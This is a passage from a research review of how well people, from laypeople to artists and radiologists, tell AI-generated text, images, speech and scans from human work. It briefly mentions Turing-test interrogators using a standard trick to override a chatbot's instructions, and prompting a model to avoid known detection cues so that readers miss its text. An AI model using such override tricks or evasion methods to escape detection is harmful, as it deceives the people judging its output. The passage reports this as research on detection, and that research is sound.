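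Liu and colleagues credit long exposure to real images partly because of results from the detection program, which compares each picture with stored patterns. On the pictures in this test, the program scored 89.8% when the patterns came from real images and 84.9% when they came from generated ones. That is a good reason to use patterns from real images in a detection program, but it is not evidence about how vision experts look at pictures. A better test would use photographers or picture editors who had seldom seen generated images.

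A small experiment with faces offers weak evidence in the opposite direction. In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces*, 20 people each looked at 360 faces, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN3, a GAN of the same family as the one that produced the droplets. Their accuracy averaged 76.8% and ranged from 64% to 95%. Afterwards they rated their experience of generative AI and their knowledge of image quality. Accuracy tended to rise with experience of generative AI but showed no clear pattern with knowledge of image quality. If familiarity with real pictures mattered most, one might have expected the reverse.

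This trend is weak evidence. The twenty participants were spread over six levels of experience, leaving about three at each level, and the researchers report no statistical test. Participants also rated their own experience at the end, after learning halfway through how accurate they had been so far, so those who heard they were good at spotting AI faces may have rated themselves as more experienced.

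### Knowledge of language models in conversation

People reading a finished text have only the text to judge, but in a conversation they can test the other party, and technical knowledge should help them do so. For example, someone who knows that a chatbot works from written instructions can tell it to ignore them, and someone who knows that its training data stop at a certain date can ask about events from last week.

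Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego have run three versions of the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages for up to five minutes and then decides who is human. In all three, they asked participants how much they knew about LLMs and how often they used chatbots.

| Experiment | Interrogators | Format | Knowledge of LLMs and accuracy | Chatbot use and accuracy |
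|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Visitors to a public website (4,730 games) | One partner, human or AI | Related (p = 0.012) | Unrelated |
| 2024 | 402 paid online participants, one game each | One partner, human or AI | Unrelated (p = 0.869) | Unrelated |
| 2025 | Undergraduates and paid online participants (1,023 games) | A human and an AI at the same time | No consistent relation | No consistent relation |

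The p-value is the probability of seeing a relation at least as strong as the one observed if none exists, so small values count as evidence of a relation. Only the first experiment appears to support the idea that knowing how models work helps and merely using them does not.

The early result was shaky. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that the result came mostly from a difference between people who knew nothing about LLMs and people who knew something, which is very different from comparing users with builders. The scoring also rewarded suspicion. The partner was an AI in 83% of the games, so an interrogator who always answered "AI" would have beaten almost everyone. If learning about language models makes people warier, the better-informed would have scored higher without being any better at telling humans and AIs apart.

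Jones and Bergen checked for this by recalculating the relation with d′. They describe the outcome as functionally similar, but every p-value was now above 0.1, so the relation with knowledge was no longer statistically significant. Knowledge may still have helped. Nearly nine in ten participants had played fewer than four games, and a d′ calculated from two or three verdicts is mostly noise, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of knowledge and suspicion.

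The second experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), was a fairer trial. Jones and Bergen registered in advance their prediction that people who knew more about LLMs would be more accurate, but those people were not more accurate. Each of the 402 interrogators gave only one verdict, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of about five percentage points, but it should probably have detected one as large as the vision experts had in Liu and colleagues' test.

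The third, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), had interrogators talk to a person and a model side by side and choose the human. Because they had to choose one of the two, being more suspicious in general could not help them. No answer in the exit survey predicted accuracy in both groups of participants, and Jones and Bergen report that even people who do research with LLMs were about as accurate as the others.

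Jones and Bergen's remark about participants who had done research with LLMs is the closest thing to a test of builders against laypeople on the same task, and it is evidence against an advantage for builders. But the comparison was not planned. Jones and Bergen do not say how many of these researchers took part, and a sample of psychology undergraduates and paid online participants probably included few. "Research with LLMs" could also mean using one to analyse survey answers. They suggest recruiting AI experts to find out whether anyone can do the task reliably.

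Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human, over the actual person, in 73% of games when its prompt told it to play a shy 19-year-old who liked the internet, used slang and wrote very short replies. They did worse than they would have by guessing, so the conversations contained usable information that they misinterpreted. Without the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in only 36% of games. A builder who knows how easily a prompt can produce sloppy spelling and a bored teenage persona might give those signs less weight, but whether builders actually do so is a separate question.

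How interrogators used their five minutes seems to have mattered more than what they knew. In 2025, the most accurate were those who said something bizarre to see the reaction or tried a standard trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Few did either. Most made small talk, and asking about the weather was among the least effective approaches. In 2023, speaking a language other than English was among the approaches associated with correct verdicts. These are correlations, so the approaches may not be what made the interrogators accurate. But they suggest that self-rated knowledge predicts so little because people who understand how a language model works may still spend the conversation on small talk.

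### Self-rated experts listening to speech

The evidence on speech covers the most people but uses the loosest definition of an expert. Among the 1,768 people who played Müller and Choong's listening game, median accuracy was 72% for those who rated their own IT skill 5, the top score, and about 67% for everyone else. Müller and Choong put the advantage at roughly four percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance with so many listeners.

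Listeners who rated their IT skill 1, 2, 3 or 4 were indistinguishable, though. If general technical knowledge helped people detect synthetic speech, those at level 4 should do better than those at level 1. The top group may have included a few people who work on synthetic speech and who raised the score of a group made up mostly of ordinary programmers. Or people who give themselves the top rating may have better headphones or try harder. The survey covered only IT skill, age and native language, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

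It is also unclear whether the top group was better at telling fake speech from genuine speech, because Müller and Choong do not report separately how often it caught fakes and how often it wrongly flagged genuine clips. The overall accuracy of 68.7%, with 71.2% on fakes and 64.1% on genuine speech, suggests that about 65% of the clips were fake, although the game was meant to present both kinds equally often. With that mixture, a listener of average ability could gain about two percentage points just by calling more clips fake, which would be half of the top group's advantage.

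The fall in d′ since 2021 makes it doubtful that listeners have only grown more suspicious. They also found some systems' fakes harder to detect, catching 74.9% of those from older kinds of system but only 65.4% of those from commercial services and from synthesisers that work like language models. The apparently stable hit rate averages these easier and harder fakes.

The genuine recordings had also changed. In the newer game, they came from three collections, at least one of which dates from after the 2021 study. Recordings with more background noise or stronger compression would draw more false alarms even if listeners were no more suspicious than before. Showing that suspicion has grown would require playing the 2021 clips to a new audience.

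The system that produced a fake voice mattered much more than the listener's expertise, which gave an advantage of four points. Hit rates ranged from 61.3% for commercial services to 85.9% for a set of fakes from ASVspoof 5, a research collection for testing automatic detectors, a gap of nearly 25 points. A speech engineer's score would therefore depend heavily on which systems' voices the experimenter chose to play.

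Practice was associated with as large a gain in accuracy as the top self-rating. The game revealed the right answer after every clip. Accuracy was 67.0% over the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20. The 2021 game produced a similar curve. Some of the rise may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of the 1,768 were still playing at round 50. But if even half of it is learning, a quarter of an hour with immediate feedback closes a good part of the gap between a novice and a self-declared expert. If the experts also played for longer, practice may account for some of their lead.

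## How frequent users of generative models perform

If exposure to generated text is enough to make people good at recognizing it, those who edit chatbot drafts for a living should do as well as people who build the models. The best evidence that they can comes from freelancers tested by Russell and colleagues, but it covers only five people, four of whom the researchers had picked for their skill.

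### Five freelancers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues hired readers through Upwork, a freelancing site, to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. In each batch of 60, half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines and subheadings. The readers saw one article at a time, without its headline. They said whether a person or a model had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their reasons in a paragraph. The researchers did not tell them which answers were wrong.

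Nine people judged the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the generated articles. Four of them, the "non-experts", had never used LLMs, had tried them only a few times or did not use them for writing. They flagged 56.7% of the generated articles and about 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. The other five regularly wrote or edited with LLMs, two daily and three weekly. They flagged 92.7% of the generated articles and 3% to 4% of the human ones, for a d′ above 3.

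The frequent users were about 95% accurate on single texts. The six people trained in natural language processing who took the 2023 test averaged 77% on single Reddit answers. Because the texts were different, the scores cannot be used to rank the two groups, but the frequent users' accuracy shows that a person can become very good at detecting generated text without building generative models.

Writing skill does not explain the result either. Three of the four non-experts also wrote, edited or taught English for a living. The fourth worked in finance and used LLMs every day, though not for writing. Four people are too few to settle the question, but their results suggest that working on a model's prose helps people detect it, and that neither writing skill nor daily chatbot use for other tasks is enough.

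The readers' explanations show where the non-experts went wrong. They took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew the particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than models, but models write more grammatically than people. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led to many of their false alarms because journalists try to sound neutral.

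The same four people did better on amateur fiction. In a pilot test with stories from a Reddit forum, they caught 62.5% of the generated stories and apparently recognised 78% of the human ones. (The published table lists the 78% as a false-alarm rate, but they would then have done far worse than chance, and Russell and colleagues write that they did better on stories than on articles.) People on Reddit abbreviate words and type in capitals, so a reader needs no experience of chatbots to recognise their writing as human.

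The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and the quality of quotations in 22%. Each user had favourite cues. One noticed names, a useful cue because an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Another considered whether the quotations sounded like speech. Because they looked for different things, they seldom all made the same mistake, and a majority vote of the five users was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

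Only 7% of the explanations mentioned factual accuracy. One reader noticed that a "quad axel" is not another name for a backflip, but these readers generally identified generated articles without asking whether they were true.

### How the researchers chose the five

Only one of the first five people Russell and colleagues tested did well. The team then recruited ten more freelancers who, like that person, had edited generated text, used LLMs frequently and had a professional background in writing or editing. The ten began with five hard articles, each of which at most two of the first five readers had judged correctly. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to the rest of the batch, where four of them reached the required 54 correct answers out of 60.

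Five of the eleven people who fit the description of a frequent user qualified as "experts". The other six may still have been better than average. Only about two in ten people would pass the short test by guessing, and five passed. The experiment shows only that some frequent users are excellent detectors, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

The 92.7% is also partly a result of selection, since four of the five had to score at least 90% on that same batch to join the group. The later batches are a fairer test because nobody had to pass them to stay in the group. Each table cell gives a person's hit rate, then their false-alarm rate, in per cent.

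| Generated articles by | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 87 / 7 | 90 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 13 | 93 / 7 | 94 / 10 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 / 0 | 87 / 10 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 10 | 93 / 0 | 95 / 4 |
| o1-pro | 97 / 7 | 90 / 10 | 17 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 79 / 3 |
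| o1-pro, "humanized" | 90 / 23 | 87 / 10 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 74 / 7 |

Over the last four batches, the five users had an average hit rate of 86% and an average false alarm rate of 6%. Without User 3, the average hit rate was 94%, so the other four had real skill that lasted beyond the batch that had qualified them.

### When the model changes

OpenAI released its o1 model during the study. User 3 had classified every article in the Claude batch correctly, but detected only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, the most capable version of o1, and d′ fell from about 4.3 to 1.2. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues asked the frequent users to list the cues they relied on and told o1-pro to avoid them. User 3 detected none of the 30 articles o1-pro then wrote.

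The cause was that User 3 treated contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them often. User 3 had not mentioned formality when explaining decisions on the two previous batches, but did so in two thirds of the explanations for o1-pro and 83% of those for the last batch. An employer would have had no warning, because User 3 almost never accused a human author of using AI, so no one would have had a reason to complain.

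User 2 had trouble with Claude, mistaking 30% of the human articles in that batch for generated ones and missing a fifth of the generated ones. This person had used only ChatGPT and relied heavily on a mental list of words it uses often, which differ from Claude's. Three others who had never used Claude still caught at least 96.7% of its articles, so a user of one chatbot can often recognise another's writing. Paraphrasing, a common way to evade detection, made hardly any difference. The frequent users mentioned typical AI words even more often for the paraphrased articles than for GPT-4o's originals, perhaps because GPT-4o had also done the paraphrasing.

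o1 may mislead laypeople in a similar way. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 403 Japanese adults read comments on government policy. About 59% thought a person had written o1's comment, compared with 44% for GPT-4o's and 45% for the one a person did write. Yet judging by counts of function words and grammatical patterns, o1's writing was no closer overall to human writing than GPT-4o's. The survey used one comment per model, so its result could be due to the particular comment.

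Word lists also go out of date because human writing changes. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared more than 37,000 papers on language processing from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Words such as "comprehensive", "utilize" and "subsequently" became more common, and a comparison with LLM-polished passages suggests that researchers' use of LLMs is responsible. Readers who rely on vocabulary will therefore wrongly accuse more people of using LLMs. Vocabulary was already a problem for the five frequent users, who mentioned it in 31% of their explanations for false alarms, typically because a journalist had written "delve" or "crucial".

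How well frequent users would detect text from the models of 2026 is an open question. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a September 2026 study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, still relies on the five freelancers for its claim that daily users can identify generated non-fiction. Russell's group has since turned to automated detection. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current models to judge about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully generated ones and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. In the earlier study, GPT-4o detected 78% of generated texts with 11% false alarms, even with a guide compiled from the freelancers' cues.

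These results show that recent model-written text still contains many traces that a skilled reader could find, and that these traces differ between companies. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Someone who uses only one company's chatbot could therefore have the same difficulty User 2 had with Claude.

### Other experiments with text

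Frequent users also did better in an older study. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, tested eight people who often used ChatGPT and nine who had never heard of it. Wang and colleagues cite figures from this study that exaggerate the gap, because they compare the users' score on pairs of answers with the novices' score on single answers. When both groups judged single answers, the users identified 81% of ChatGPT's answers in English and 86% in Chinese, while the novices identified 48% and 54%.

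Guo and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, so the users may have caught more generated answers than the novices only because they were more suspicious. Their results on pairs help to check this. By the √2 rule, an unbiased reader who is right on 90% of pairs should catch about 82% of single generated texts and wrongly flag about 18% of human ones. In English, the users were right on 90% of pairs and caught 81% of single generated answers. In Chinese, the figures were 93% and 86%. Both results fit the rule closely, which suggests that the users could tell the answers apart. The novices judged no pairs, so the same check can't be applied to them. Their hit rate looks like guessing, but if they flagged few human answers, they had some ability. On one set of Chinese questions, they flagged only 13% of ChatGPT's answers, which were about three times as long as the human ones. They may have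 assumed that the fuller answers were written by people.

In two much larger experiments, frequent users did little or no better than other participants. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. How often participants used AI did not predict their accuracy, whether or not they were told the right answer after each pair. Zhao and colleagues found an advantage for frequent chatbot users in only one of four conditions.

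The Czech result does not rule out a moderate effect. Among participants without feedback, who averaged 55.4%, the confidence interval includes a doubling of the odds of a correct answer from the bottom to the top of the eight-point usage scale, which could mean 71% instead of 55%. The task also gave frequent users less opportunity to apply what they know. The passages had only about 100 words, and GPT-4o had to continue an existing text in that text's style, which probably suppressed many of the model's habits. Russell and colleagues' articles were about seven times as long and mostly in the model's default style. The Czech questionnaire also asked about any use of AI, so a student who asked a chatbot for recipes every day would count as a frequent user.

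A larger survey, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), adds little. It found a correlation of 0.35 between people's self-reported familiarity with fake news and their ability to judge whether a person or a model had written a news item. But models had written about 98% of the items, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would have scored well. The numbers are also inconsistent, since the paper counts 2,318 judgements, but 1,054 people who each judged at least five items would have produced over 5,000. All six models in the survey date from 2024 or earlier.

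### Confidence and accuracy

Confidence was a poor guide to skill among the readers in Russell and colleagues' study. In the first batch, the non-experts were right about 52% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The frequent users were right about 95% of the time and rated theirs at 4.39.

The frequent users noticed when the task became harder. Their average confidence fell to 4.21 with o1-pro, and in the last batch they gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest rating. But an average over five people cannot show whether User 3 was one of those who felt less sure.

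The Czech participants without feedback did worst when they felt most certain. Each extra point on a seven-point confidence scale was associated with about 13% lower odds of being right, and those who chose the top rating were wrong more than half the time. Milička and colleagues trace many errors to fixed ideas about AI writing, such as that it is static and formal. A passage that matches one of these ideas could make a reader confident in a wrong answer. Something similar may have happened in the Japanese survey, where people were more confident about o1's comment than about GPT-4o's, although o1's fooled more of them.

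Confidence tracked accuracy better for images than for text. Moeßner and Adel's participants caught 85% of the images made from detailed prompts, with an average certainty of 3.91 out of 5, and 74% of those made from three-word prompts, with an average certainty of 3.49. A malformed hand in an image is firmer grounds for certainty than the impression that a paragraph is too smooth.

### Why use seems to help less with pictures

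The two main comparisons for images used models that are now several generations old, and both found modest effects. In Lu and colleagues' test with Midjourney V5, people who had tried AI generators scored 3.7 points higher on generated pictures than those who had not, and 0.7 points higher on photographs. Greater suspicion would have lowered their score on photographs, so the advantage, if real, came from being better at telling the two apart. But it is tiny, and with groups of 27 and 23 people it could easily be due to chance.

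Moeßner and Adel compared the groups by F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of flagged images that really were generated. This makes it hard to say how much of the gap between the "once" and "sometimes" groups was due to skill. Two thirds of the images were generated, so a person who flagged every image would have scored 0.80, not far below the participants' average of 0.86. Experienced users may have scored higher partly because they flagged more images.

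Frequent use of generative models probably helps people less in detecting generated images than in detecting generated text. Even untrained viewers know how many fingers a hand has, and Moeßner and Adel's mostly inexperienced participants did well. The non-experts who read articles had no such knowledge to help them, because clues like the word "crucial" or a scientist called Emily are not errors.

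People also use text and image models differently. An editor goes through a draft line by line and removes the phrases that sound wrong, which is close to practising detection. Someone who needs a picture for a presentation may glance at four versions and pick one. This person learns to reject obvious failures, but experimenters leave those out of their tests. Lu and colleagues, for example, had annotators remove any generated picture that looked fake at first glance.

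However, the text and image results differ partly because the experiments tested different kinds of people. The text experiment selected the best of a group of professional editors, while the image experiments compared ordinary people who had used a generator a little with people who had not. A fair comparison would recruit illustrators or retouchers who correct generated pictures every week and give them the same kind of qualifying test.

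### Whether use produces the skill

Frequent users may be good at detecting generated text because they have read a lot of it. Alternatively, people who are already sensitive to prose style may be more likely to find work correcting chatbots. Six of Russell and colleagues' ten recruits failed to qualify, even though all ten had relevant experience. Exposure was therefore not enough for everyone, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

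However, the successful readers could hardly have learned what they knew without exposure to generated text. Literary talent alone would not tell a reader that GPT-4o often uses the name Emily. The errors also fit this explanation, since the vocabulary of an unfamiliar chatbot misled User 2 and the tone of a new one misled User 3. A general skill at judging prose should have been less sensitive to such changes. Most likely, people learn these patterns by using the models, but differ greatly in how much they notice and remember.

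If using a chatbot teaches people to recognize its writing, they can learn quickly. ChatGPT had been public for only about two months when Guo and colleagues published their comparison, so their frequent users had a few weeks' experience at most. But people who took up a new chatbot at once probably differed in other ways, such as technical background, from people who had not heard of it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test people who do not use chatbots, randomly assign half of them to write and edit with one for a month or two, and then retest everyone.

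## How domain experts perform: artists, radiologists, teachers and voice specialists

An illustrator who has never used an image generator may still notice that a picture breaks the rules of watercolour. How much domain expertise helps depends heavily on the material. Artists clearly outperform laypeople at recognising generated art, while lecturers and clinicians judging prose often do little better than chance.

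### Artists and visual professionals

*Organic or Diffused* tested the largest group of domain experts. The researchers collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, from anime to oil painting. A captioning program described some of these works, and five image generators, including Midjourney and DALL·E 3, turned the descriptions into 350 matching pictures. Three groups judged 20 images each: people from a crowdsourcing site, professional artists who volunteered through social media, and a few well-known artists the research team knew to be experienced at identifying AI images. The rates below exclude "not sure" answers.

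| Judges | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 crowdworkers | 59.3% | 40.8% | 59.2% | 0.47 |
| 3,803 professional artists | 74.6% | 23.5% | 75.3% | 1.38 |
| 13 expert artists | 85.4% | 20.8% | 83.0% | 1.87 |

The professional artists caught more generated pictures than the crowdworkers and mistook fewer human-made pictures for AI, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. It is harder to establish how much of their lead comes from knowing art. The artists volunteered out of interest and took longer over each image, while the crowdworkers were paid two dollars for ten minutes' work. The artists had probably also seen and discussed more AI pictures.

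The 13 experts' further lead is even harder to attribute to artistic skill, because the team chose them for their experience with AI images. Their scores on individual generators suggest that this experience mattered. They caught 87% of Midjourney's pictures, compared with 62% for the other professionals. But they caught only 65% of the pictures from Adobe Firefly, then the newest of the major generators, compared with 75% for the other professionals. The researchers think the experts had grown too used to the flaws of popular generators. However, the percentages imply that the experts judged only 23 pictures from each of these two generators, so the gap on Firefly is about two pictures.

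The experts could describe faults that few laypeople would notice. The researchers showed them the six generated pictures that had most often fooled the other professionals and asked what would identify each one as AI. One watercolour had white quills on top of a dark area. Watercolour is transparent, so painters work from light to dark and cannot paint white over a dark patch. One sketch mixed pencil with charcoal and had an odd halo around the lines. In a roughly brushed oil painting, the moon was a perfect circle that looked digital. The experts already knew that the pictures were generated, so they might not have noticed the same faults unprompted.

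The scores for each style only partly fit this account. The professionals did best on cartoons and fantasy art (82% each) and worst on oil and acrylic paintings (66%). If they had relied mainly on the physical limits of paint, they should have done best on watercolours and oils. On the easier styles they mentioned hands, hair, eyes and armour that should have been symmetrical. Noticing these takes practice at drawing and a habit of looking closely, but no knowledge of pigments. Many of the volunteers may also have worked digitally and known little about oils.

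Knowing how a picture ought to look also causes false alarms. One human painting showed a moonlit bedroom in which the shadow of a window latch did not line up with the latch. Expert artists took this for a generator's mistake, but the painter had probably been careless. The experts wrongly flagged a fifth of the human works, only slightly fewer than the other professionals. If experts judged authenticity this way, students and amateurs would be most at risk of being wrongly flagged, because their work contains the most mistakes.

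A commercial detector called Hive was right on 98% of the same pictures and flagged no human work, so the pictures contained more evidence than the experts used. But when the researchers treated some pictures with Glaze, a tool that adds faint distortions to protect artists from imitation, Hive missed 21% of the generated pictures and the experts missed 9%, although the experts again flagged about a quarter of the human works. Faint distortions can confuse a program that relies on statistical patterns, but they don't remove visible errors such as badly drawn hands.

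Experts had a smaller lead in a study that defined expertise more loosely. *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* (Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) compared 71 "visual professionals" with 90 other people. The professionals had either studied or worked for at least two years in a field such as photography, design or advertising. Everyone judged 24 generated pictures and eight stock images of people, landscapes, everyday scenes and objects. The professionals caught 62% of the generated pictures and the others caught 60%. The groups differed more in how often they mistook stock images for generated ones, which was 17% of the time for the professionals and 25% for the others. These rates give a d′ of about 1.25 for the professionals and 0.93 for the others.

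That gap is based on only eight stock images, and Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues report no significance test for it. The gap could come from familiarity with stock photography, whose even lighting and posed smiles might look artificial to people who know it less well.

The kind of picture may partly explain why the visual professionals gained so little, since a generator can break few rules of craft in a picture of a sunflower or a beach. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the artists in *Organic or Diffused* beat the crowdworkers by 13 percentage points on photographs too. The artists' greater interest in AI images may account for some of the difference.

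### Tissue samples and medical scans

Kidney tissue is useful for testing whether familiarity with real images helps people spot fakes, because most people have never seen it under a microscope. Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, tested 816 students at German universities, of whom 526 had worked with tissue images in biomedical training and 290 had never seen one. Each student judged eight real images of mouse kidney and eight made by Stable Diffusion. The experienced students classified 69.3% of the images correctly, and the others 54.5%. Neither group was biased towards answering "real" or "fake", and sensitivity (d′) was about 1.0 for the experienced students and 0.2 for the rest.

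Hartung and colleagues' study comes closer than Liu and colleagues' experiment to testing whether exposure to real images helps, because few of the students can have had practice with synthetic tissue. Ten of the 526 experienced students made no mistakes, compared with none of the 290 inexperienced students. The researchers call the experienced students "experts", but most were undergraduates, and a working pathologist might do better.

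The fakes were also fairly crude. The generator was trained on only three real images for some of them and 15 for the others, whereas a forger could use far more. Both groups of students found the fakes based on 15 images harder to recognise.

In *Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals*, four experienced pathologists did no better than chance at telling 40 real image patches of a kidney cancer from 40 synthetic ones. Yet on real and synthetic patches alike, they agreed with the researchers' grading program 92% of the time about whether the tumour was low-grade or high-grade. The generator had evidently reproduced the features pathologists use to grade tumours, so knowing those features did not help them find the fakes.

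General-purpose image models can also make convincing scans. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI and Google the findings from 320 real radiology reports and asked for matching chest X-rays. For half the images, they also gave the model a healthy person's X-ray to alter. Four radiologists then judged the 1,280 synthetic X-rays and 320 real ones, one at a time.

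The radiologists caught only 45.0% of the synthetic X-rays but wrongly flagged only 7.6% of the real ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.31, close to the professional artists' 1.38, and their criterion (c) was about 0.78, a strong lean towards accepting an image as real. With a neutral criterion, the same sensitivity would produce about 74% accuracy. Radiologists rarely have reason to doubt that an X-ray came from a patient, and they may have carried this assumption into the experiment.

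A second task confirms that the radiologists could see more than their first answers suggest. They looked again at the altered X-rays they had accepted as real, each paired with a real X-ray of the same disease, and had to pick the fake. They were right 79% of the time with images from OpenAI's model and 84% with images from Google's. Part of the improvement must come from having a real image for comparison.

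The radiologists caught 56% of the images that the models had made from text alone but only 34% of those made by altering a healthy person's X-ray. An altered X-ray keeps much of the original anatomy and background texture, so the model has less to get wrong and anatomical knowledge helps less. The radiologists caught 55% of the generated images showing collapsed lungs, compared with 39% to 45% for the other three diseases. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble drawing the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

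### With and without a warning

Radiologists aren't ordinarily told to look out for fakes, and an early experiment with lung scans suggests how much this matters. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes GANs trained to tamper with CT scans by redrawing small cubes of tissue, either to add nodules that looked cancerous or to replace real ones with healthy tissue. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 were fakes. They found cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and no cancer in 81 of their 90 readings of scans with cancer removed. Only one of them mentioned anything odd afterwards, some noise at the site of one removal.

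The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 70% for added nodules, but only from 96% to 90% for removed ones. The earlier rates include an automatic screening program, which the attack also fooled. The two trials are not strictly comparable, since the radiologists made diagnoses in the first and judged authenticity in the second. Removals were probably harder to detect because they leave only ordinary tissue, with nothing in particular to examine, while an added nodule can look wrong. After the warning, the radiologists also mistook a good deal of genuine anatomy for tampering.

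In a recent experiment, 17 radiologists in six countries rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays that included some made by ChatGPT, and then answered whether they had noticed anything unusual. According to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, 41% of the radiologists spontaneously identified AI images. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports the count as seven of the 17 realising that the set contained fakes.

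After the warning, the radiologists classified an average of 75% of the ChatGPT images correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. They averaged 70% on chest X-rays from RoentGen, which Stanford researchers built to generate such images (Tordjman, 2026). Both averages are close to the 74% that the four radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment would have reached with a neutral criterion. Nobody asked Tordjman's radiologists to classify each image before the warning, so the study does not show how much the warning raised their accuracy.

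Specialists may also fail to use what they know until someone tells them that an image is fake. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists three real photographs and a ChatGPT picture of a face with vitiligo, a disease that turns patches of skin white. Hair growing from such patches typically turns white too, but the eyebrows and beard in the generated picture had kept their colour. The study's three leading vitiligo specialists all called the picture real, then pointed out the dark hair after the researchers revealed the answer. Eight of the nine trainees recognised the picture as fake, but none of the nine mentioned the hair. They pointed to the picture's texture or to digital noise instead.

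Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that one generated picture is too little evidence to show that expertise is a handicap. The published accuracy figures imply that the 22 experienced dermatologists flagged the real photographs as fake in 40 of 66 judgements but the generated picture in only eight of 22, so they were not simply too trusting. One of the real photographs came from a stock library, and its polish may have misled them.

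### Years of experience

If knowledge of real cases helps people spot fakes, those with more years of practice should spot more of them. In *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images* (Sodmann, Weber and colleagues, 2026), 53 endoscopists judged 20 real and 20 generated images of bowel polyps. They caught 66% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 20% of the real images. Several said they were mostly guessing and had to rely on reflections and blur, which have little to do with medicine.

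In *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes*, Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues (2026) had dentists, dental students and laypeople judge photographs of finished orthodontic treatment and smiles that ChatGPT had "perfected". The dentists caught 39% of the generated smiles and wrongly flagged 12% of the real ones. The laypeople caught 41% and wrongly flagged 7%, so the dentists' training gave them no advantage.

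| Images | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays by ChatGPT and RoentGen | 17 radiologists with 0 to 40 years of practice | No correlation between years and accuracy |
| Chest X-rays altered by OpenAI and Google models | Radiologists with 20, 16, 13 and 4 years | Caught 43%, 30%, 51% and 12% |
| Bowel polyps | 46 endoscopists with over 1,000 colonoscopies, seven with 400 to 1,000 | The seven were more accurate |
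| Smiles | 76 dentists, 63 dental students | d′ of 0.89 and 2.08 |
| One face with vitiligo | 22 experienced dermatologists, nine trainees | 36% and 89% caught the fake |

More experienced participants did better only with the altered chest X-rays, and that study tested just four radiologists. In the side-by-side task, the two most senior picked the fake at least 91% of the time, while the other two did so 61% to 79% of the time. The evidence that juniors do better is not much stronger. The dental study used three generated smiles, the vitiligo study used one face, and only seven of the endoscopists had less experience.

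Individuals also differ widely for reasons unrelated to seniority. AuntMinnie's *Tampered medical images can fool both AI and radiologists* reports accuracies from 29% to 71% among five radiologists who looked for fake mammograms. When accuracy varies this much between individuals, a small sample can show little about the effect of experience.

People seem to learn the useful knowledge early. The German students who had some experience with tissue images scored 15 percentage points higher than those without it, but decades more practice don't reliably improve performance. Younger clinicians may also be more familiar with AI images, which would offset what their senior colleagues gain from practice.

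The kind of expertise may matter more than years of experience. RSNA reports that radiologists who specialise in bones and joints were significantly more accurate than their colleagues. The ChatGPT images had overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and fractures that often broke only one side of the bone, flaws these specialists are well placed to notice.

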